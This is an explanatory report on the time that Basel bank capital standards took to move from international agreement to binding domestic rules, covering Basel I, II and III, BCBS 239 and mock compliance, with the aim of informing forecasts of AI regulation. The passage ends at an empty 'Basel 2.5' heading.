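# How long international financial rules take to bind, and what that suggests for AI regulation

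## How an international bank standard becomes a rule that banks must follow

If governments agreed on rules for AI systems today, a developer would not have to obey them in any country until that country had turned the agreement into law, set a date from which firms must comply, and given some authority the power to punish those that do not. Bank regulation has gone through this sequence several times since the 1980s, and the dates are on the public record.

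People who forecast AI policy look at that record because it is long and covers many countries, while the first broad AI laws are only a few years old. The comparison may not hold if banks and AI developers are too different.

### What bank capital is

A bank makes loans and buys securities mostly with money it has borrowed from depositors and investors. Its capital is the funding it does not have to pay back, chiefly the money shareholders have put in and the past profits the bank has kept. On the balance sheet, capital equals assets minus debts. Capital is a source of funds, as deposits are, but it differs from them in that it can absorb losses. Bankers talk of "holding" capital, and Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, warn against picturing it as cash in a vault.

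Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 92 of deposits and other debts and 8 of capital. If some borrowers default and the bank loses 5, its assets fall to 95, but it still owes 92. Capital absorbs the whole loss, falling to 3, and the depositors lose nothing. If the bank had started with debts of 96 and capital of 4, the same loss would have made it insolvent, with assets of 95 and debts of 96.

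A minimum capital ratio limits how small that cushion can get. Suppose the minimum is 8% of assets. The first bank started exactly at the minimum, but it now has capital of 3 against assets of 95, or about 3.2%. It can raise 4.6 of new share capital and use the money to pay off debt, which brings its capital back to 7.6, or 8% of its assets. Or it can shrink, but capital of 3 supports assets of only 37.5 at that minimum, so the bank would have to shed more than half of its loans.

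The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lays out the consequences that U.S. rules set for a shortfall. A bank below 8% may not pay dividends. Within 45 days, it must file a plan to restore its capital, and it needs permission to make acquisitions or open branches. A bank below 6%, as the example bank now is, can also be forced to sell new shares.

Actual rules multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight, and the ratio compares capital with the weighted total. US rules give US government bonds a weight of 0%, most first mortgages 50% and most loans to companies 100%. At an 8% minimum, $100 of company loans needs $8 of capital, $100 of mortgages needs $4, and the government bonds need none. Regulators can therefore loosen a capital rule without changing the minimum ratio. Halving an asset's weight reduces the capital it needs by as much as halving the minimum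 for that asset would, which is why so much of the argument over bank rules concerns weights and who gets to calculate them.

### Why countries wanted a common minimum

The idea of international bank standards goes back to a bank failure in West Germany. On 26 June 1974 the German supervisor withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, only the country's 35th largest bank, which had lost heavily on currency trading. The supervisor acted after the close of business in Germany but during the working day in New York, so several banks that had already paid Herstatt marks in exchange for dollars never received the dollars.

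The trouble then spread to banks that had no deal with Herstatt. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) reconstructs the next few weeks from Bank of England files. New York banks held back outgoing payments until the money to cover them had arrived, and on two or three days the clearing of payments ran until one in the morning. The New York Clearing House then allowed its members to recall a payment the morning after sending it. Bankers in London and the Netherlands protested, because nobody abroad could now be sure that a dollar payment was final. One merchant bank told the Bank of England that finding six-month deposits, which used to take five minutes, now took half a day.

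At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, responded by setting up a standing committee of bank supervisors, now called the Basel Committee. Its first product, the Concordat of 1975, shared out responsibility for supervising banks' foreign branches and subsidiaries. By its own account, the committee made capital its main focus only in the early 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis increased concern that large international banks were running down their capital while their risks grew.

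By then competition was a second motive. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money does, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, notes in *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025). A country that requires more capital therefore raises its own banks' costs, and foreign rivals with laxer supervisors can undercut them. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the first capital accord, names both aims: making the international banking system sounder and reducing "an existing source of competitive inequality". These aims can conflict, because a government that cares mainly about the second has little reason to apply a new standard before its competitors do.

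### The Basel Committee and its standards

The Basel Committee now has 45 member institutions, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. (A jurisdiction is a country, or the European Union, that makes and enforces its own rules.) A secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, staffed largely by people on loan from the members, does the administrative work. The Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS) oversees the Committee, appoints its chair and endorses its major decisions. GHOS members head the same kinds of institution that send delegates to the Committee, so they are in effect the delegates' bosses.

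Neither body can make law. The Basel Committee's *Charter* states, "Its decisions do not have legal force." Members promise to write each standard into their domestic rules on the Committee's timetable and to let other members review the result. The standards are minimums, so members may go further. If a member is late, no international court can fine it. A Basel standard legally binds a bank only through the law that implements it, such as an American rule or a European regulation.

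The Committee has produced three generations of capital standards. Basel I, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. Basel II, in 2004, tied the weights more closely to measured risk, which large banks could estimate with their own models, and added supervisory review and public disclosure. Basel III, which began in 2010 after the financial crisis, required more and better capital and added liquidity requirements and a leverage ratio that does not use risk weights.

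### The route from agreement to obligation

The last part of Basel III is an example of this process. The Committee agreed on most of it in December 2017 and finished the part on trading losses, the market-risk standard, in January 2019. In the United States, the package is called the "Basel III endgame".

Drafting took most of a decade. GAO reviewed nearly 600 internal documents from the US agencies and found that working groups of specialists wrote proposals and passed them to a policy group, which passed them to the Basel Committee and, where necessary, to GHOS. Any of the upper levels could send a text back. Banks volunteered data so that the drafters could estimate how much capital each version would require. The Committee must consult the public on every standard, normally for 90 days. For this package it issued 13 consultation papers and received about 750 letters, just under a fifth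 of them from the United States.

The Committee decides by consensus, and this shapes its standards. US law forbids the use of credit agencies' ratings in capital rules, so the standard on credit risk includes an alternative method for countries with such a ban. The members could not agree on how to treat government debt, so the old standard remained unchanged.

With GHOS's endorsement the text was final. That is the agreement date, and on that day no bank had to do anything new.

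Domestic rule-making comes next, and it differs a good deal between jurisdictions. In the United States, Congress has given three agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) the power to set capital requirements. The agencies publish a proposed rule and later a final one. Their authority comes entirely from domestic statute. After a federal appeals court ruled in 1983 that weak capital ratios alone did not justify an order against a bank, Congress passed a law that November to give the supervisors clear power over capital levels. Agreement in Basel does not oblige the agencies to issue a final rule. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the Basel III endgame among proposed rules.

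The European Union has two instruments, regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve by passing their own laws, generally within two years, according to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*. This adds a second round of lawmaking, in which up to 27 states can miss the deadline. A state that does so can face an infringement procedure and, eventually, a financial penalty from the EU's Court of Justice.

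The EU used both a regulation and a directive for the final Basel III package. It published them together on 19 June 2024, and they entered into force 20 days later. Banks had to comply with the regulation from 1 January 2025, while the directive, which had to pass through national law first, became applicable on 11 January 2026, according to the Bundesbank's *The EU banking package*. The phrase "entered into force" can mislead, because banks did not have to comply with the regulation until almost six months after that date. The European Commission's *Implementing EU law* more safely describes regulations as becoming binding on their date of application.

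The domestic adoption date is the day a jurisdiction publishes its final rule, and the application date is the day firms must start to follow it. The rule may not apply in full at that point, because regulators often let banks meet a new requirement in steps or exempt some business for a time. The full phase-in date is the day the last such concession ends. Under the Basel Committee's own timetable, some elements of the final package were to phase in over the five years after the planned start.

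From the application date the work passes to supervisors. They examine banks' books, and they can compel a bank to correct what they find.

### How the Committee checks its members

The Committee cannot force anyone to adopt its standards, so it relies on publicity. In 2012 it set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), which separately assesses whether a jurisdiction has adopted a standard on time and whether the rule it adopted matches the standard.

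To monitor timeliness, the Committee has each member report its own progress on each standard and publishes the results on a dashboard. The dashboard is the natural starting point for measuring delay in bank regulation, but its entries are self-reported and don't show how faithfully a published rule follows the standard.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes how peer reviewers check that domestic rules are consistent with the international standard. A review takes about a year from start to published report. For roughly three months, a team of experts from other jurisdictions compares the domestic rules with the standard, line by line. For each departure, the team assesses how much it affects a sample of banks, which should normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. The team then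 assigns one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant or non-compliant. A jurisdiction cannot use stricter rules in one area to offset weaker rules in another.

Lateness can also affect the consistency grade. Reviewers count it as a departure from the standard when a jurisdiction gives its banks a longer transition than the standard allows. A jurisdiction that has not published all its final rules by a set date receives a temporary "non-compliant" grade by default. The reviews seem to influence members somewhat. According to the Basel Committee, many jurisdictions brought their rules closer to the standard during the first round of reviews, between 2012 and 2016. The Handbook encourages this by giving credit for corrections that a jurisdiction makes before a cut-off date.

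Peer review is also slow. The Basel Committee's current round, which covers the leverage ratio and the revised risk weights, is scheduled to run from late 2026 to mid-2030, ending more than twelve years after the December 2017 agreement. The reviews assess the text of the rules. The Handbook tells assessors not to verify whether banks follow a rule that matches the standard, and it leaves the quality of supervision to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, so a jurisdiction can hold the top grade for a rule that its supervisors barely enforce.

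## What it means for a rule to bind

One person can report that a bank rule took two years to arrive and another that it took nine, and both can be right because they measured between different events.

### Five dates

A hypothetical rule shows how far apart those events can be. Suppose the Basel Committee decides that banks must hold more capital against loans to shipping companies, and finalizes the text on 1 January 2001. One member country publishes its final rule two years later. Banks there must comply from the start of 2006. The requirement starts at 4% of the value of the loans and rises by 1.5 percentage points every January until it reaches 10% in 2010. The country's parliament wants to give banks a year to get their reporting right, so it lets the supervisor impose penalties only from 2007.

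| Date | What happens | Invented rule | Years after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The drafters settle the final text | 1 January 2001 | 0 |
| Domestic adoption | A jurisdiction publishes its own final rule | 1 January 2003 | 2 |
| Application | Firms must start to obey | 1 January 2006 | 5 |
| Enforcement | An authority first has the power to penalise a breach | 1 January 2007 | 6 |
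| Full phase-in | The last transitional discount or exemption ends | 1 January 2010 | 9 |

An official who tracks adoption would put the lag at two years. A bank's compliance department would put it at five years, and a critic who thinks anything below 10% is not the agreed rule would put it at nine.

The enforcement date is when authorities can begin to enforce a rule. The first fine or order may come years later or never. In bank regulation, the enforcement date usually coincides with the application date because supervisors already have powers over banks' capital. The gaps between the dates can vary, and in an emergency a government can put nearly all five on the same day.

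### Where to start counting

The starting point is also a choice. Suppose a wave of shipping bankruptcies in 1996 had prompted the invented rule. The rule would have taken 14 years to bind if we count from the bankruptcies to the full 10%, but only three if we count from the domestic rule to its application.

Counting from the crisis shows how long a known danger went without a remedy, which is often what people want to know. But the answer depends on which crisis is chosen. The first capital accord took 14 years if counted from the failure of Herstatt in 1974, but only about six if counted from the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s.

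The first consultation has a definite date, but it is a poor guide to when serious work began, and the time from consultation to agreement varies a lot. The Committee published a draft of the first Basel III package in 2009 and announced the agreed version in 2010, but the final package took most of a decade.

The Basel Committee has also used a later starting point. Its *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) counts from the day each jurisdiction published its proposed rule, based on the judgement that banks and investors typically begin to adjust then, without waiting for the final rule. This suits a study of banks' behaviour but is less useful for measuring delay, because a jurisdiction that took five years to propose a rule after the standard was agreed would look no slower than one that proposed it the next day.

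The date of agreement is the clearest point from which to start measuring. By then the members have decided that there will be a standard, and the remaining question is how long it takes to reach firms. This measure excludes the negotiation, so a forecaster who starts before a text exists has to estimate the negotiation time separately and add it.

### A test of binding

A rule binds a firm when an authority can already penalise a breach and the rule requires something the firm would not otherwise do. None of the five dates alone shows that a rule has changed anything.

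Three banks in the shipping example show why both conditions are needed. A bank with capital of 3% against its shipping loans falls short from January 2006, but nobody can penalise it until 2007. A bank that would hold 8% without the rule does not have to change until January 2009, when the minimum reaches 8.5%. A bank that would hold 12% without the rule never has to change, so the rule never binds it. The date a rule starts to bind therefore depends on the firm as well as the rule.

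Economists often call a constraint binding only when a firm is right at the limit, or when the firm reaches that limit before another. The Committee uses the word this way when it notes that the leverage ratio binds only a minority of banks. The two-part test is broader. If a bank holds 12% capital because the minimum is 10% and it wants a margin for bad years, the rule binds it even though it is above the minimum, because it would hold less without the rule.

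A rule can also apply on schedule and require nothing new. For example, a temporary multiplier cancels the effect that the EU's market-risk rules would otherwise have on capital.

The test's weakness is that nobody observes what a bank would have done without the rule. Whether a rule required a real change therefore always has to be inferred, and in some cases the inference is shaky.

### In force but not met

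During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many large banks could not quickly add up their own risks. A bank that has grown by buying other banks may keep its loans, trades and foreign subsidiaries on separate computer systems, so finding out how much one failing client owes the whole group can take days of work with spreadsheets. In January 2013 the Basel Committee responded with BCBS 239, a set of principles on how banks collect and report risk data. Eleven of the principles apply to banks and cover matters such as governance, computer systems, accuracy and timeliness. The banks on the November 2012 list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the wider financial system, had until January 2016 to meet them.

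The first review after the deadline, published in March 2017, found only one bank fully compliant, according to A-Team Insight's *BCBS says bank compliance with risk aggregation principles is unsatisfactory*. Three banks fully complied in the supervisors' next assessment, later in 2017. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) found that none of the 34 banks it covered met every principle at the end of 2018. In the latest count, which uses data from June 2022, two of 31 banks did, but there was no single principle that all 31 had fully put into practice, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023).

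These counts include only banks that got the top mark on all eleven principles. Most banks scored at least "largely compliant", meaning only minor work remained. The mark also depends on how closely the supervisor looks. The Basel Committee attributed the count's fall from three banks to zero partly to deeper analysis and to projects that had grown in scope. Banks tended to rate themselves more highly than their supervisors did, and some considered themselves fully compliant while partway through multi-year programmes to repair their data.

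Even so, progress had nearly stopped. The average score, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, according to a calculation by the accounting firm PwC cited by GARP (2026), a professional association of risk managers. In the 2019 survey, 23 of the 34 banks had expected to comply fully by 2020, and another six by 2021. The Basel Committee blamed old and fragmented computer systems, and programmes that boards had neglected and underfunded.

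Supervisors have mostly responded by writing to a bank about what they found or ordering it to commission an independent review. In many places they could also have imposed costlier measures, such as a higher capital requirement or a limit on dividends, but they very rarely did. In 2023 the Basel Committee urged them to consider using such measures more. There are some signs of a firmer line in Europe. A timeline by EDM Council (2026), a trade association for data managers, lists a dedicated campaign of on-site inspections by the European Central Bank and a guide to its expectations. But the Committee has published no new count. In January 2026 its *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) described meeting the principles' aims as "a continuous effort" and gave no figures.

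BCBS 239 did not bind the banks in jurisdictions that never wrote its principles into their own rules. Elsewhere, supervisors could penalise a bank for poor risk data, and the principles plainly required work that many banks would not have done unprompted, given how reluctantly they paid for it. Under the test, the principles bound those banks from the deadline, and most of the banks broke them, at least in part.

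It is better to count a rule as binding once supervisors have the power to penalise firms for breaking it, even if they enforce it only by letter, and to report separately whether they have used that power. A stricter test, under which a rule binds only once somebody has paid a penalty, would wrongly imply that a rule every firm obeyed from the first day never bound.

The first group of banks was due to comply three years after the agreement. By June 2022, nearly nine and a half years after the agreement, there was still no general compliance. Statisticians call a lag like this censored, because only its minimum length is known.

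### Adopted in form only

Countries outside the Basel Committee have made no promise to apply its standards, yet many report that they do. In *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, Jones and Zeitz (2017) examined how substantial this reported adoption is. They used surveys in which the Financial Stability Institute, which trains bank supervisors, asked regulators outside the Committee which parts of Basel II and Basel III they had put in place and when. They divided Basel II into ten parts and Basel III into eight, and coded the answers of 100 jurisdictions up to 2015.

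By that year, 11 years after Basel II was agreed, 71 of the 100 jurisdictions were applying at least one part of it. The average jurisdiction was applying only 3.52 of the ten parts, so Basel II was less of a global standard than the count of 71 makes it look. Just 15 had adopted eight or more parts, and 18 of the adopters had taken only one or two. For the newer Basel III, 41 jurisdictions had adopted something, but the average was 1.34 parts out of eight, and five jurisdictions had reached six.

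Regulators mostly chose the simpler parts. Only 19 jurisdictions let banks calculate any of their risks with their own models, the main innovation of Basel II. Of the 41 that had begun on Basel III, 34 had adopted its stricter definition of capital, but only 10 had adopted its rules on the risk that the other party to a derivative defaults. Jones and Zeitz attribute much of this to the rules' complexity. Basel I was 30 pages, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600, and a supervisor in a poor country may have very few people who can check a bank's risk model. Some gaps are harmless. Liechtenstein was the only jurisdiction in the survey to have adopted the extra requirements for global systemically important banks, because almost none of the others is home to such a bank.

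Poorer countries had adopted less. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* counts 22 parts of the standards, including some emergency revisions from 2009, and reports how many of them 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries applied in 2015. Nineteen applied none, 21 applied one to nine, and five applied 10 to 13. Of the 11 countries and regions that the programme studied closely, only three had put any part of Basel II or III into effect in 2015, but all except Ethiopia had done so by January 2019.

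Regulators answered the survey voluntarily and nobody checked their answers systematically, although spot checks of national rules mostly agreed with them. Regulators with progress to report were probably more likely to reply. If so, actual adoption was even lower.

When a regulator adopts only part of a standard, anyone can see what is missing. It is harder to detect when a regulator adopts the whole rule and then doesn't enforce it. The political scientist Andrew Walter called this "mock compliance" in work on Asian countries after their financial crisis of the late 1990s. Walter found that powerful family-owned banks in Malaysia and Thailand strongly resisted disclosure rules that would have revealed how much they lent to related parties.

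A regulator can have good reasons to adopt a rule it does not mean to enforce. Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, found that regulators tend to match the countries where their own banks do business and the countries whose regulators they meet in professional networks. To a lesser extent, they match their rivals for investment. Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks in 2008. Colombia, whose foreign-owned banks came from rich countries that were well advanced with Basel II, had adopted six of its ten parts. Madagascar, whose foreign-owned banks came from France, Mauritius and Mali, had adopted one. A regulator that wants to match other countries gets much of the benefit from announcing the rule, because foreign supervisors and investors can read the rulebook much more easily than they can watch an inspection.

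Partial adoption is only a small problem for the test, as long as each part of a standard has its own set of dates. If a country has adopted the definition of capital but ignored the liquidity rules, the delay before the liquidity rules bind is still growing.

Many of the rules that countries did adopt fail the test for a different reason: they required little change. In a 2011 World Bank survey that Jones and Zeitz cite, only 15% of regulators outside the Committee said that Basel II had significantly affected how much capital their banks held. Banks in developing countries often already hold much more capital than the international minimum, either because their business is risky or because their government requires it. More than a third of African regulators set capital standards higher than those of Basel II and Basel III. When a country adopts the Basel minimum, a bank that already meets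 a stricter national minimum does not have to hold any more capital.

Mock compliance is hard to classify. The supervisor has the legal power to penalise and the rule requires a real change, so on paper the rule binds. Only the supervisor's conduct shows that it does not, which is another reason to track when a power is first used as well as when it is created. Jones and Zeitz note that researchers have also documented the practice among the Committee's own members. The Committee's peer reviews would not find it, because they compare texts.

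### Obeyed before it was law

Banks met the main capital requirement of Basel III before the law required them to. They must hold common equity Tier 1 (CET1), the best-quality capital, which consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits, of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. An additional buffer of 2.5% brings the target to 7%, and a bank that dips into the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses. Global systemically important banks also face a surcharge. The Committee announced the package in 2010, with a timetable that ran until 2019.

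Twice a year the Basel Committee collects data from a sample of banks and calculates what their capital positions would be if every transitional concession had already ended. At the end of 2013 the large international banks in the sample were €15.1 billion short of the CET1 target, including surcharges. Six months later the gap was €3.9 billion, and all of them met the 4.5% minimum, according to the Committee's figures in InvestMacro's *All major global banks now meet Basel III requirements*. All 100 large banks had reached 7% by the end of 2014, according to *Global banks in compliance with Basel III minimum capital standards* in the trade newspaper Investment Executive. The Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* for June 2015 confirms that all 101 large banks in its sample met the target with surcharges included. A year later, the Committee reported that virtually all participating banks,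 including small ones, did so too. The remaining shortfalls were in lower-quality kinds of capital.

The large banks met the full CET1 target about four years before the end of the phase-in, which raises a serious objection to measuring regulation by its legal dates. If the purpose of the rule was to get banks to hold more capital, it had largely succeeded by 2014, and the lag of more than eight years from agreement to full phase-in overstates how long the rule took to work.

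The usual reply is that the banks moved early because of the law. Investors could see each bank's ratio, knew what it would have to be by 2019, and did not want to own the last bank to reach it. On this account, the legal deadline changed banks' behavior before it arrived, and could do so only because it was credible.

The Basel Committee's 2022 evaluation offers some support for this. The average CET1 ratio of the banks in its data rose from around 7% in 2011 to around 13% in 2021, mostly because banks kept profits and issued shares. To estimate how much the reforms contributed, the evaluators compared banks that started with low ratios, and so had more to do, with banks that started higher. For each percentage point lower a bank's ratio was when its country proposed the rule, the ratio had risen by an extra 0.08 points after one year and 0.18 points after five. Nearly half of the five-year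 catch-up therefore came in the first year after the proposal. The costs of debt and equity also fell for banks that complied, and fell more for those that had started with less capital, as one would expect if investors were rewarding progress towards the requirement.

But the catching-up is small compared with the overall rise. By these estimates, a bank that began at 5% would gain about 0.7 points more over five years than a bank that began at 9%, while the average ratio rose by around six points over the decade. The comparison cannot explain the part of the rise that all banks shared. The reforms affected every bank and surely caused some of it, but banks and their investors had also just been through a crisis, and banks then had years of steady growth and low interest rates in which to rebuild. Banks with unusually low capital might well have caught up somewhat under any rules. The evaluators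 acknowledge that the reforms did not affect banks at random, and that some banks may have started to adjust before their country proposed anything.

The objection is therefore right about this requirement, since banks changed their behaviour years before it was fully phased in. But this does not show that firms generally move ahead of the law. Many of the banks that reached the capital target four years early missed the deadline for BCBS 239 and were still missing it more than six years later. A profitable bank can build capital by paying out less, whereas replacing a tangle of old computer systems takes years of work. Investors can also compare capital ratios across banks, because each bank publishes a single number. The Committee's reviews of risk data are anonymous, so investors cannot learn from them which two banks passed. It is reasonable to expect early compliance where outsiders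 can measure and reward it and where firms find the deadline credible. Where those conditions are missing, firms are more likely to comply after the legal date than before it.

### The lag to compare

Legal dates can fall before or after behaviour changes, so the best single measure is the date a rule starts to apply, which is not heavily biased either way. Domestic adoption comes too soon, because a published rule may oblige nobody for years, and full phase-in can come much too late. Most members were applying the capital standard in the first Basel III package by the end of 2013, about three years after agreement, and all the large banks met the full target a year later. That was much closer to the date of application than to full phase-in.

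The lag from agreement to application is also easy to measure, because governments publish both dates for almost every rule, in banking and in AI. Establishing when firms changed their conduct usually takes a study. The other dates should be reported alongside the lag where they would change the conclusion. The enforcement date matters when a law postpones penalties, the full phase-in date when the first version of a rule requires very little, and the years of negotiation when no text yet exists.

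## The planned phase-in: Basel I, Basel II and the first Basel III package

Part of every lag in bank regulation is deliberate. When the Basel Committee agrees a standard, it also sets the date on which banks must start to follow it, usually at least two years away, and often later dates on which the requirement rises. Regulators call this a phase-in. Only delay beyond the planned date counts as slippage.

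### Why rule-makers grant years on purpose

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion and common equity of €3.5 billion, and its regulator demands that equity equal 7% of risk-weighted assets by tomorrow. The bank could double its equity by selling €3.5 billion of new shares, but every other bank would be trying to do the same. If it cannot find buyers, it has to halve its risk-weighted assets, and many of its customers lose their loans. Given six years, the bank needs to add just under €0.6 billion a year. If it earns €1 billion a year and does not grow, it can do that by keeping about 60% of its profits.

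The governors and heads of supervision who approved Basel III said that the transition would let banks meet the new capital ratios by retaining earnings and issuing shares "while still supporting lending to the economy" (Basel Committee, *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital standards*, 2010). Their figures for the end of 2009 showed that large banks as a group needed a significant amount of extra capital, although most smaller banks already had enough.

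A phase-in also gives banks time to build systems. To use its own models under Basel II, a bank needed records of past defaults, software to process them and its supervisor's approval. An international bank might need approval in several countries.

A third use of the time is to find out what a new rule would do. When the Committee surveyed its members in early 2009, it found supervisors using more than 25 measures and concepts to monitor banks' liquidity, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010). Nobody had much data on how a common ratio would behave. The Committee therefore scheduled several years of observation before its new liquidity rules applied, and reserved the right to revise them. It treated the leverage ratio similarly. Supervisors would monitor it from 2011, banks would publish it from 2015, and it would become a requirement in 2018 after any final adjustments.

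The drawback of a long phase-in is that banks stay under-capitalised for longer, and a crisis may come before it ends. The Committee tried to limit this risk. In 1988 it expected banks below the new minimum not to let their capital fall, even temporarily, while they built it up. In 2010 it told banks below the final target to be careful about paying out profits, and said countries with excessive credit growth should consider moving faster. Any country may shorten the transition. Canada required its banks to meet the 2019 capital levels from the start, though it still gave them time to replace kinds of capital that no longer qualified.

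### The Basel III steps

In 2012 the Committee's secretary general, Wayne Byres, called the approach "hasten slowly", according to WatersTechnology's *Basel Group Lays Out Long-Term Rules Plans*. Each step took effect on 1 January. The common equity percentages are shares of risk-weighted assets.

| Year | Minimum common equity | Conservation buffer | Minimum plus buffer | Share of new deductions applied | Other planned start |
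|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | none | 3.5% | none | |
| 2014 | 4.0% | none | 4.0% | 20% | |
| 2015 | 4.5% | none | 4.5% | 40% | Liquidity coverage ratio |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% | 60% | |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% | 80% | |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% | 100% | Net stable funding ratio, leverage ratio |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 100% | |

The old minimum for common equity was 2%, so the first step was the largest. The column of deductions matters as much as the ratios. Basel III requires banks to subtract from their equity certain assets that may be worth little in a crisis, such as tax savings that a bank can use only if it makes a profit. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 and common equity of 7.5, of which 2 consists of such tax assets, and its national rules had let it count all 7.5. In January 2013 it appears to have already passed the 2019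 target. By 2018 it has to deduct the full 2, which leaves 5.5 against a requirement of 6.375. The bank is now short of capital and faces limits on its dividends, even though it has lost no money.

Some concessions lasted beyond 2019. Banks had issued hybrid securities, part debt and part equity, that no longer qualified as capital under the new definitions. The Committee let banks count 90% of the outstanding amount in 2013 and lowered that share by ten percentage points each year, so the allowance ended only in 2022, eleven years after the agreement.

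### Basel I met its date

The 1988 accord had a simpler timetable. For the first two and a half years, banks faced no formal minimum capital ratio, though some countries thought 5% a reasonable early goal for the weakest. Banks then had to reach 7.25% by the end of 1990 and 8% by the end of 1992. The definition of capital also tightened over time, as it later did in Basel III. At first, lower-quality items could make up as much as a quarter of a bank's core capital. That limit fell to a tenth by the end of 1990 and to zero two years later. The accord's text, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), stresses that no bank below 8% would have to take "immediate or precipitate action".

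Countries quickly wrote the accord into their rules. The US agencies finalised theirs in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, an archived summary. That year the European Community also passed a directive requiring a capital ratio of 8% from January 1993. Japan tested its banks at the end of their financial year, in March 1993. In September 1993 the Basel Committee confirmed that banks with material international business in the Group of Ten countries were meeting the minimum.

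That statement came from the supervisors responsible for the result, and it does not cover purely domestic banks. Even so, no later accord kept as close to its timetable in all the major jurisdictions. Basel I also had advantages that later standards lacked. It was short, the Committee was still a small group of rich countries, and banks had four and a half years to reach a single ratio.

### Basel II and the American trial period

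The Committee proposed a replacement for Basel I in June 1999. After receiving more than 250 comments, it postponed the plan, intending to finish the text in 2002 and apply it in 2005, according to Investment Executive's *Basel committee delaying implementation of accord*. It agreed on Basel II in June 2004. Banks were to start using the simpler methods at the end of 2006 and the most advanced models a year later.

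The European Union and Japan roughly kept to these dates. An EU directive applied the simpler methods from January 2007 and the advanced ones from January 2008. Japan applied them in the same order, at the end of March 2007 and the end of March 2008.

The United States took much longer. Its agencies decided to impose only the advanced methods, and only on the largest international banks, while letting others opt in. Before proposing a rule, they asked banks to estimate their capital requirements under the new system. The results worried the agencies, so in April 2005 they postponed the proposal. That September they announced a new schedule in the Federal Reserve's *Banking Agencies Announce Revised Plan for Implementation of Basel II Framework* (2005). No bank could begin even a trial of the advanced methods until January 2008, a year after Basel II was supposed to start.

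*US departs from Basel II*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, attributes the delay to the unexpected results and domestic political pressure. The agencies seem to have feared that capital requirements would fall too far, since they added safeguards. For at least three years after the trial, they would limit how much capital a bank could save by switching. When the agencies settled their remaining differences in July 2007, the Federal Reserve gave the first-year limit as 5%.

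US regulators published the final rule, *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007), in the Federal Register on 7 December 2007. It took effect on 1 April 2008, according to the FDIC's *Risk-Based Capital Rules* (2007). By then the United States had missed both of the Committee's start dates, and its large banks still did not have to meet a capital requirement calculated under Basel II. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Statement on Basel II Advanced Approaches Qualification Process* (2008), a bank first had to adopt an implementation plan, then complete a trial called a parallel run, and then pass through three transitional periods.

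During a parallel run, a bank calculates its capital ratio every quarter under both the old method, Basel I, and the new one. The Basel I ratio still determines whether the bank has enough capital, while the supervisor uses the new results to check the bank's models and controls. A bank could leave the parallel run only after at least four consecutive quarters that satisfied its supervisor. The agencies planned a parallel run for 2008, so the first banks could have switched to the new method in 2009.

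At the end of September 2011, every US bank required to adopt Basel II was still in its parallel run and reporting its official ratios under Basel I, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress report on Basel III implementation* (2011). A later Committee report listed the United States and China among five members that had not yet implemented Basel II, according to American Banker's *Regulators see early progress on Basel III but more work ahead*. Regulators in both countries were still assessing whether their banks met the conditions.

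On 21 February 2014 the US agencies let the first eight banking groups, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, leave the trial. The groups began using the new ratios in the second quarter of that year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014). Wells Fargo did not complete its trial until March 2015 (Federal Reserve, 2015). Even for the first eight, nearly ten years had passed since the Committee agreed on Basel II.

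The Committee had agreed on Basel III more than three years before that, and the United States had already begun to apply it. The US version required these banks to meet the minimum ratios under both the advanced method and the ordinary one. A bank's own models could therefore raise its capital requirement but could no longer lower it, which removed much of a bank's reason to want Basel II.

The case also shows how status tables can mislead. American banks had to plan and run the trial from 2008, but they did not have to meet the new capital requirement until April 2014, which is the better application date. In its 2011 report, the Committee gave the United States the top score for Basel II, "final rule in force", and used a separate colour code to mark jurisdictions that had not completed the work in practice. Anyone who read only the score would put the American application date at April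 2008.

The official documents do not fully explain why a one-year trial lasted more than five years. The financial crisis was probably a major reason. Banks and supervisors had more urgent work, and the crisis had exposed weaknesses in Basel II, so there was little reason to hurry. It is not clear that the delay did harm, because it kept in place an older rule that the agencies thought might be safer. The American experience is therefore useful evidence of how long a trial can run when firms need a supervisor's approval to leave it, but weak evidence of how long it takes to impose a stricter rule.

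### Basel 2.5

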